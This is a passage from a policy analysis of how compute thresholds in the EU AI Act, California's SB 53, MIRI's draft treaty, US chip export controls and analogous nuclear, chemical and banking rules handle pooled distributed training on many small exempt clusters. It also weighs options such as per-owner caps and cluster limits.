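Neither the EU's threshold nor California's depends on where the chips are, and no pooled training run has come close to either. The largest, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of that needed to reach California's.

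These thresholds are stricter for pools than for data centres, because they are based on the number of operations performed, with no adjustment for the efficiency lost to pooling. If pooling requires six times as many operations, a pool that performs 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that a data centre could have trained with 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP. A pool would therefore reach California's threshold with a considerably weaker model than a data centre would.

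A harder problem is deciding which operations count toward a training run. California's SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This matters for pools that start from an open model, as INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 did. If the original developer used 9×10²⁵ FLOP and a pool added 2×10²⁵, the finished model would be above the threshold.

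It is less clear whether the pool would have any duties. The law applies to a "frontier developer", a person who trains or initiates the training of such a model and has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. It is unclear whether someone who continues another developer's work can count the earlier compute as their own. The law also doesn't mention the compute used to generate training text with a separate model, which is the easiest work to distribute across separate sites.

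Harned describes a related gap in the EU's rules. A company could train a large model outside the EU, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one in Europe. The smaller model might be nearly as capable but stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by other evidence, such as benchmark results, so the company might gain nothing.

Both thresholds depend heavily on what developers report. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a report by the time it releases a model to others, but it doesn't have to notify anyone before training. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the law's approach as very light-touch and reliant on transparency. A project with a coordinator, such as Pluralis, could at least add up its own operations. If a pool has no coordinator, the law doesn't make anyone responsible for the total.

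Even a pool that reported itself would have fairly light duties. Only developers whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments. A volunteer project would have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

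The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Such verification is difficult for pools, which is the main weakness of applying a training-run threshold to them.

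### The draft treaty's two limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would also limit unmonitored hardware to make training runs easier to verify. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI until developers can build it safely. No government has adopted the treaty.

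The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP. The top threshold is deliberately low, and the treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek v3, which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce these thresholds, the treaty would move all large sets of chips into declared facilities. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or, since an amendment in 2026, more than the memory of 16 H100s. Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

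- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines have a combined bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The US definition required a single location, fast links and high capacity. Here, a cluster only has to exceed the capacity or memory limit and meet any one of the three tests, so the definition covers much more. The capacity limit is also about 6,300 times lower.

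The draft avoids the US order's ambiguity about number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the result is nearly the same.

The third test applies directly to pooling. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each and links of at most 4 gigabits per second. Each node would be exempt on its own if housed separately, but together they trained one model on up to 112 chips and would be a covered cluster. Likewise, the 2,600 people with 15 H100s each in the opening example could all keep their chips without declaring them, but could not legally use them together.

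Taken literally, the test is too broad because it covers any shared workload. Folding@home's 280,000 graphics cards would form a covered cluster even though they simulated proteins. The treaty would then require owners to move their cards into declared facilities, which is very unlikely to be the intention. A narrower test could apply only to shared AI workloads.

The bandwidth test is also unclear. The draft adds up the bandwidth between separate machines, so about 420 home connections of 60 megabits per second could together exceed the limit of 25 gigabits per second. But the explanatory notes compare that limit with the speed of an ordinary internet connection, which suggests that Scher and colleagues were thinking of faster individual links.

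### How long one exempt cluster would need

The limit of 16 is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach 50% of their peak speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (1.6×10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run a hundred times as large would take a hundred times as long, which is two years. The same calculation gives these times for the other thresholds, and for a cluster of 64 H100s:

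| Threshold | FLOP | 16 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| Treaty: ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 73 days | 18 days |
| Treaty: ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 6 months |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 200 years | 50 years |

These assumptions favour the person training the model, as they should for a safety limit. With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost seven years to reach 10²⁴.

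An exempt cluster could reach the limit for further training of an existing model in less than eleven weeks (second row), so the cluster limit does much less to enforce this training limit than to enforce the ban on training new models. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit for further training because many capable models are already public and governments can't recall them.

The two-year figure also assumes that the cluster is used alone. Eight exempt clusters could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months if they lost no time to communication. The treaty would prohibit this, but the small size of each cluster would no longer make such a run impractical. The treaty therefore relies on enforcement of its ban on shared workloads to prevent pooling.

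### What Article V exempts

Under Article V, each country has to locate its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It must also submit a register of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Transfers of AI chips also need approval from the coalition's technical body, normally with 14 days' notice.

Smaller sets of chips can remain undeclared as long as nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for forbidden training. Article V also bars countries from splitting up a covered cluster so that its parts fall below the limit. This rule against compute structuring does not cover a pool whose members bought their chips separately.

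For those owners, Article V relies partly on monitoring sales. Countries must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips and detect new covered clusters. According to the notes, this means monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every such chip and sale but left that out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain unrecorded once countries have catalogued the large clusters.

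This seems reasonable for data-centre chips, but consumer cards are different. No contributor's card in the Pluralis-8B run was powerful enough to reach the monitoring threshold. The better consumer cards may total roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, and they were never in large clusters.

The stock of exempt cards could also keep growing, depending on whether the final definition of AI chips covers gaming cards. Article VI requires monitoring of new AI chips from the factory until they are in declared clusters. The draft defines AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, but it lists graphics processors among them and says an annex would need to be more precise. If the annex included gaming cards, nobody could sell new ones for home use; otherwise, millions more would reach homes every year.

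The ban on shared workloads should be fairly easy to enforce against projects like those of Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI, because they recruit contributors in public. It is harder to enforce against unannounced projects, because each small set of chips is lawful on its own and inspectors don't routinely visit undeclared hardware.

### Why the 2026 amendment added a memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how memory was added to the cluster definition, which originally limited only computing capacity. The definition's drafters set the connection threshold at 25 gigabits per second because almost no homes have connections that fast, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. They also expected slower connections to be impractical for training large models.

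Methods such as DiLoCo weakened that second assumption, because INTELLECT-1 and Google's run across four regions used slower links. A bandwidth limit low enough to exclude such runs would also cover many ordinary offices and some homes.

The amendment limits each undeclared set to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because it determines how large a model each node can hold, and a computing limit alone doesn't restrict it. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80:

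| | Limit on computing only | Limit on computing and memory |
|---|---|---|
| H200s in an exempt cluster | 16 | 9 |
| Total memory | 2,256 GB | 1,269 GB |
| Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | 141 billion parameters | 79 billion parameters |

Training a larger model then requires splitting each replica across several nodes, which must exchange activations over slow links. The pool also needs more nodes for the same computing power, because each node can have only nine H200s. The amendment changes nothing for H100s, which reach both limits at 16 chips.

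MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on undeclared hardware and quintuples the number of nodes needed. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to much larger scales. The numbers are rough because the penalty for using thousands of replicas is so uncertain. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) writes that recent advances could let developers train frontier-scale models on scattered hardware, and recommends limiting both the memory and the computing capacity of clusters, alongside chip tracking and other measures.

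The memory limit makes pools more expensive and easier to notice, but it doesn't limit the number of exempt clusters, so MIRI's claim that the amendment closes the loophole is too strong. MIRI also relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to find clusters that break the rules. The definition counts only accelerator memory, so a system such as MegaTrain, which relies on a computer's ordinary memory, could train a larger model within the limit.

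The limit also affects consumer hardware. A set of 54 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed it, so a visual-effects studio or a large gaming venue might have a covered cluster. MIRI's explanation describes a limit on "high-bandwidth memory", which data-centre chips use and gaming cards generally don't. The treaty's wording, "accelerator memory", is broader and would include both kinds of chip.

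### Whether 16 is too low

A commenter on the draft argued that the limit should be about 64 H100s. The largest known training run had used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the commenter calculated how long 16 H100s would need for it at 50% utilisation, with a rounded 16-bit speed:

5×10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25×10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years

That is far longer than the ban would probably last, and runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. The commenter therefore proposed that an exempt cluster should need about 50 years to match the frontier. With a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 16 H100s would need 198 years, so an exempt cluster could be about four times that size.

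The drafters replied that the two sides disagreed mainly about how much training to allow. The treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the commenter's figure. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach the threshold in six months.

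The drafters also recommended calculating with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. That change alone cuts the commenter's answer from 64 chips to 32. Another reader objected that the past 50 years had brought much more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction in the required compute each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years. The commenter's assumption is plausible only if the treaty's ban on AI research nearly stops that progress.

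Developments in 2026 weaken the case for 64 further. The commenter's method is sensible, but its result depends on how much compute it takes to train a model near the frontier. McCandlish's statement about Claude suggests that 10²⁶ FLOP is now enough. If so, the method gives a limit of about 13 H100s with 16-bit numbers and 6 with 8-bit numbers.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. The three-year limit would be close to the power of a single workstation card. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because governments would otherwise have to monitor ordinary computers.

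The practical argument against a lower limit is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 partly because enforcement gets even harder below that, and partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

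The proposal acknowledges that the limit may have to fall to 8. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

The commenter's calculation and the two-year estimate both cover only a single cluster, and pooling strengthens the case for a low limit. With a limit of 64 H100s instead of 16, a pool would need a quarter as many members for the same capacity, and each member could hold a replica with 320 billion parameters instead of 80 billion. With a limit of 8, a pool would need twice as many members as with 16. But INTELLECT-1's nodes, with exactly eight H100s each, would still be exempt, and the treaty would allow any number of them unless it also capped the total.

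## Limits on totals in export controls and arms control

Other rules that exempt small items differ widely in how they treat totals. US export controls mostly apply to each chip separately. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention limit a whole country's total, and US banks add up each customer's cash transactions.

### Small chips that add up to a large one

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast and had fast connections to other chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia legally avoided the restriction by designing chips for the Chinese market with connections slower than the limit.

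In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export-control agency dropped that limit. It also addressed another workaround, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips that together match a restricted one. The solution in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was a measure called performance density:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

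performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. A later version of the rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800. An H100's TPP is 15,824. The draft treaty by Scher and others also measures chips by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operations.

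The strictest controls apply to a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a designer has a chip with a TPP of 4,800 on a die of 800 square millimetres and divides it into equal smaller chips:

| Number of chips | TPP of each | Die area of each | Density | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 800 mm² | 6.0 | Yes |
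| 2 | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | Yes, because of density |
| 3 | 1,600 | 267 mm² | 6.0 | Yes, because of density |
| 4 | 1,200 | 200 mm² | 6.0 | No |

Dividing a chip reduces its TPP and its area by the same factor, so its performance density stays the same. Splitting a chip therefore doesn't avoid the controls until each piece has a TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's. A designer would have to divide an H100 into ten chips to make the pieces exempt, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

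A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon. Nvidia made the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, low enough to be exempt. Seven H20s can perform slightly more operations than one H100, but they need seven times as much silicon. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

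The performance density threshold makes it more expensive to replace a restricted chip with several weaker ones, but it doesn't limit how many exempt chips a buyer can have.

### The exemption for gaming chips

The density test does not apply to chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Such a chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, however small its die. Under the 2023 rule, exports to China fell into these categories:

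| TPP and density | Data-centre chip | Other chip, such as a gaming chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, high density | Licence | Exempt |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, medium density | Advance notice | Exempt |
| Anything lower | Exempt | Exempt |

High density means at least 5.92. Medium density starts at 3.2, or at 1.6 for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. In the table, "advance notice" means the exporter had to notify the government before the first shipment and wait up to 25 days for a decision.

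The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the exemption so that the new limits would not cover more and more ordinary chips. It also asked the public how to identify other chips that would raise no concern about training large AI systems.

The limit of 4,800 is about 0.3 H100-equivalents, which was also the average for contributors' cards in the Pluralis-8B run. About 130,000 gaming chips just below the limit could perform as many operations as the 39,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, before any loss from pooling. The exemption would cover all of them, even if they were in one hall training a model together, because it depends on how the maker designs and markets a chip, not on how the buyer uses it.

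### Small orders and country caps in the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that did count chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then created exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could generally receive chips without a licence, while the strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed in place. Everyone else faced limits on quantity:

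| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 | Each owner of the chips |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Each country |
| Approved national companies | 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Each company in each country |

A country that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap doubled. Companies from allied countries could apply for a global approval to place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all such countries combined.

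The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for the first route, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Exempting them would save a lot of paperwork.

The small-order allowance was a per-owner cap, and the rule had a practical way to add up purchases from different sellers:

1. The buyer certified to each seller that the new order would not take its total for the year above 26.9 million TPP, counting small orders from all sellers.
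2. The seller sent the certificate to the government within 30 days of the export.
3. The buyer notified the government when it reached the limit.
4. Sellers also reported shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

Only direct sales to the final owner qualified, so chips could not pass through a distributor and go uncounted in the buyer's total. The government would have received certificates from every seller and could have checked whether a buyer's combined orders exceeded the limit.

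But the rule did not limit the total that buyers could acquire through small orders. These orders did not count towards the country cap, according to the White House, and each buyer's allowance reset every January. Ten organisations in one country could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year from 2025 to 2027, for a total of 51,000. This is slightly more than the country cap, all of which would have remained available to other buyers.

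Another gap may have been that affiliated companies could each use the small-order allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the computing power of parents and subsidiaries together when it calculated a globally approved company's total, but its explanation of the small-order allowance refers only to the individual owner of the chips.

The bureau described small orders as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. This is true of a single order, since 1,700 H100s at 30% utilisation perform about 4×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. But 23 organisations with one year's allowance each could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Pooling so few large clusters would waste relatively little compute. At a penalty of 1.5, roughly what the best optimisers achieved with this many replicas, about 35 organisations would be enough. An allowance of 1,700 H100s is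 therefore far too large to prevent pooling, though the rule wasn't meant to do so.

The rule also changed the advance notice for weaker data-centre chips and powerful gaming chips. Exporters would have had to say whether the buyer planned to combine the chips into a cluster and, if so, give the TPP of the finished cluster. Officials would then have seen the planned total even when each chip was acceptable on its own.

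Nobody knows how well any of this would have worked, because the government never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, formally rescinded it.

### A limit tied to sales in the United States

A different kind of total applies to sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, an exporter must show, among other things, that

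TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

Both totals count a single product. The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, the limit for China and Macau would be 300,000. If US customers then received another 200,000, the limit would rise to 400,000.

This limit is much easier to administer than a count of chips in use because the seller already has most of the records needed to calculate it. Exporters must provide evidence, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.

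However, this limit does little to restrict what China can train. It has no fixed maximum and rises whenever US sales do. Each product has its own limit, so a second qualifying chip would raise the total. The formula also leaves out Chinese-made chips and the gaming cards that need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio fits that aim better than it would fit a ban on training above a fixed size.

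Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres outside China. The November 2026 rule requires licences for exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for US-based companies. The remote-access requirement depends more on where the customer is headquartered than on where the chips are.

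### Nuclear material that leaves safeguards on request

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its standard agreement with these countries, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and has three paragraphs on exemptions.

Paragraph 36 exempts material because of its type or use, at the country's request. It covers gram quantities in instrument sensors, recoverable material used in non-nuclear activities, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. The paragraph sets no limit on the total.

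The United States seems to be stricter here. *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, lists almost the same uses but applies the quantity limits in the US safeguards agreement to them.

Paragraph 37 lets a country exempt other material for any peaceful purpose, but caps the total at any one time. The most sensitive materials share a limit of one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment e, the share that consists of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction:

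counted weight = weight × e, if e is at least 20%

counted weight = weight × 5e², if e is below 20% but above the natural level

The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20%. A country that used its whole allowance on one material could exempt these amounts:

| Material | Counted weight per kilogram | Largest exempt amount |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.9 kg | 1.1 kg |
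| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.2 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 0.0125 kg | 80 kg |

Like the H100-equivalent, the formula converts unequal items to a common unit, so nobody gains by choosing a different mix. A country can also exempt less sensitive materials, up to separate limits of 10 tonnes for natural and slightly depleted uranium, 20 tonnes for more depleted uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium. The IAEA's board can raise all these limits, but it must raise them equally for every country.

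The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first nuclear weapon. A country can exempt at most 1 kilogram, an eighth of that amount, no matter how many laboratories hold it. The cap applies to each country separately, so eight countries could together exempt enough for a weapon, but they would then have to combine their plutonium.

Under paragraph 38, if a country wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the agreement must provide for safeguards to apply to the exempt material again. Otherwise, a plant could add exempt material to its safeguarded stock and confuse the accounts. The paragraph has no equivalent rule for combining two exempt stocks. Material exempted under paragraph 37 hardly needs one, because the combined stocks are still within the national limit.

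The IAEA can apply these limits because a country reports its nuclear material before asking to exempt any of it. The IAEA keeps an inventory of the reported material, and each request specifies an amount, so both sides know how much has left safeguards. Most exempt chips, by contrast, were never in anyone's inventory.

### Limits on chemical weapons agents at three levels

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 places its tightest controls on the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list that includes sarin, mustard gas and the poison ricin. Countries can still make and keep small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. The convention's annex on verification sets limits for the country, for each facility and for small laboratories:

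| Level | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Annual national declarations |
| Main production site, one per country | Within the national limit; reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each | Yes |
| One other site for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
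| Laboratories for the same peaceful uses, excluding protection | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The main site's equipment is also limited. Vessels larger than 5 litres can have a total volume of at most 500 litres, and the site can't run its production lines continuously. This restricts how quickly a country could exceed the one-tonne limit.

The last row is the closest match to an exempt chip cluster. A laboratory that makes 90 grams in a year does not have to appear in an international declaration, and the convention doesn't limit the number of such laboratories. It would take more than 10,000 of them, each making just under 100 grams, to produce a tonne in a year. Their output still counts towards the country's one-tonne cap, whereas the Diffusion rule's country cap did not count exempt chips.

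The weak point is that international inspectors cannot add up amounts that nobody declares to them, so the government has to know what its own laboratories make. This is manageable because few laboratories have any reason to make these chemicals, and even 1,000 of them together could make only a tenth of the national limit.

The convention also tracks transfers between countries. A government can transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which cannot pass them on to a third country. Both governments must normally notify the international inspectors 30 days in advance. They can wait until the time of the transfer if it contains no more than 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical tests, but the shipment is still counted.

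### Adding up cash transactions

Banking rules deal with small amounts that change hands constantly. Since the 1970s, the US Treasury has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Two further rules stop customers from avoiding these reports by splitting cash into smaller transactions.

Under the aggregation rule, a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has made a reportable deposit of $11,000, whatever their reasons for making two deposits.

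The aggregation rule doesn't cover deposits on different days or at unrelated banks, so a separate law prohibits structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a report. Depositing $9,000 on each of ten days is a crime if done for that purpose, even though no day's total reaches the threshold. It is legal if a shopkeeper is depositing each day's takings.

Proving why someone split a transaction can be difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf paid a gambling debt with cashier's cheques of less than $10,000 each, which he bought with cash at several banks. In 1994, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown he knew that splitting transactions to avoid a bank report was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

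Neither rule adds up the transactions of unrelated people. If 1,000 customers each deposit $9,000 of their own money, the bank receives $9 million and files no report under the $10,000 rule. This is reasonable for cash, because the rules are meant to detect what one person or group is doing. The same approach would be a serious gap in a rule on computing, because the members of a pool can also be unrelated.

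### How chips differ

Chips last for years, so purchases under a yearly allowance accumulate. An organisation that bought 1,700 H100s every year for five years would have 8,500, if none of them failed. A daily limit on cash doesn't have this effect, because exceeding it only triggers a report. The chemical convention limits both the amount a country holds and the amount it acquires in a year. The Diffusion rule's country cap also counted the installed total and subtracted chips that failed or left the country. Plutonium lasts far longer than any chip, which is one reason the nuclear exemption limits the stock instead of annual purchases.

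Exempt chips are also far more numerous, since they include most graphics cards in home computers. The IAEA can consider requests for exemption because governments keep accounts of nuclear material and comparatively few sites handle it. No government could realistically consider a request for every graphics card, and when a new cap took effect, millions of cards would already be in homes with no register of who owns them.

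The largest difference between chips and nuclear material is that owners can combine chips without moving them, by training one model over the internet. Eight kilograms of plutonium spread across eight countries cannot become a weapon until someone ships it across borders, where customs officers and inspectors might find it. A national cap alone therefore doesn't limit an international pool of chips, and safeguards that resume when materials are in the same building would miss such a pool. Article V of the draft treaty tries to solve this by prohibiting the connection between the chips.

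Pooling chips wastes some of their capacity, whereas combining eight separate kilograms of plutonium wastes none of it. But pooling chips is easy to reverse. A nuclear inspector can look for material that has gone missing from one site or appeared at another. If a thousand owners connect their chips for 100 days and then disconnect them, an inspector who checks the chips' locations will find no change.

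## Which limits on totals would suit exempt AI hardware

A regulator who wants to limit pooling could restrict the size of each cluster, the total hardware each owner holds, the total in a country, the conduct of whoever coordinates a pooled run, or the speed at which exempt devices exchange data. How well each limit works depends mostly on who owns the hardware.

Rahman's simulator of pooled training gives a realistic size for a test. In it, 23 clusters of 16 H100s, with connections of 300 megabits per second, match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre within about two years. That is the EU's threshold and ten times the largest run that the draft treaty by Scher and others would allow. The 368 H100s and their servers cost about $19 million. The same capacity could have three kinds of owner:

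- One company owns all 23 clusters and keeps them in 23 towns.
- Twenty-three companies each own one cluster on paper, but the same person controls all of them.
- About 1,230 volunteers each lend a graphics card worth 0.3 H100-equivalents, the average in the Pluralis-8B run. They would train more slowly than the clusters, because no card can hold a large model.

The draft treaty's ban on shared workloads would make all three runs illegal, but inspectors would still have to find out which chips were working together. The table shows whether each limit would cover the hardware or the run:

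| Limit | One owner, 23 sites | 23 nominal owners | 1,230 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cluster threshold | No | No | No |
| Per-owner cap | Yes | Only if the regulator knows who controls the companies | No |
| National cap on exempt chips | Only if very low | Only if very low | Only if very low |
| Duty on the coordinator | Yes | Yes, but someone must identify the coordinator | Yes, if there is a coordinator |
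| Limit on data exchange | New chips only | New chips only | New chips only |

### A lower threshold for each cluster

A lower threshold changes the number of sites but not the total:

number of sites = total capacity ÷ threshold

If the threshold fell from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, the company would need 46 sites instead of 23. At a threshold of 1, it would need 368. The volunteers would be unaffected unless the threshold fell below 0.3.

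Extra sites make a pool harder to run. Each one needs power and maintenance, and Rahman points out that every additional worker could report the operation. But a threshold alone can't prevent pooling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. They concluded that governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

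To enforce a lower threshold, a government has to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect clusters of 16 to 100 to take until the second year, although Article V gives governments only 120 days to find them all. They list single H100-equivalents as "never". They rate eleven ways of finding chips, from satellite images to sales records. They consider inspections and interviews very useful for clusters of 100 but only somewhat useful at 16, and none of the eleven useful for single chips.

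A much lower threshold would therefore mainly burden university departments, small companies and others who follow the rules. They would have to move their chips to declared facilities and use them remotely.

### A cap for each owner

A per-owner cap limits the total AI hardware that one person or organisation can hold, including its affiliates' chips. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents because a cluster of that size would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The per-owner cap would also have to be 16 H100-equivalents to give the same protection against someone with several exempt clusters. The small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion rule was about a hundred times too large for this purpose.

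Applied to the three situations, a cap of 16 gives these results:

| Situation | Registered owners | Held by each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, 23 sites | 1 | 368 | 352 over the cap |
| 23 nominal owners | 23 | 16 | All at the cap, or 352 over if counted together |
| Volunteers | 1,230 | 0.3 | Each uses 2% of the allowance |

The company in the first row would have to sell 352 H100s or move them to a declared facility. The outcome in the second row depends on whether the regulator goes by the company register or knows who is really in charge.

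Sellers can check who owns a buyer before they deliver chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend specialised software that searches company filings and other public information for a buyer's links to restricted organisations. They rate such checks as moderately effective and not invasive. A per-owner cap would need similar searches for buyers who share an owner. These checks can't track what happens after a sale, so a regulator would also need to know about resales and changes of control. That is difficult because a few large distributors supply many small resellers worldwide.

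Insiders may know more than the filings show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. By May 2026, the US Senate had passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Rahman. Such rewards could also help enforce a per-owner cap.

The cap would also have to cover rented chips. Sixteen H100s running for two years provide about 280,000 chip-hours, which could serve as the limit for each customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. With a warning at half the limit, a cloud company would alert the regulator once a customer had used 140,000 chip-hours, without needing to look at the customer's data or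 code. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper, finds that cloud companies already have most of the information needed to estimate the type and size of a workload.

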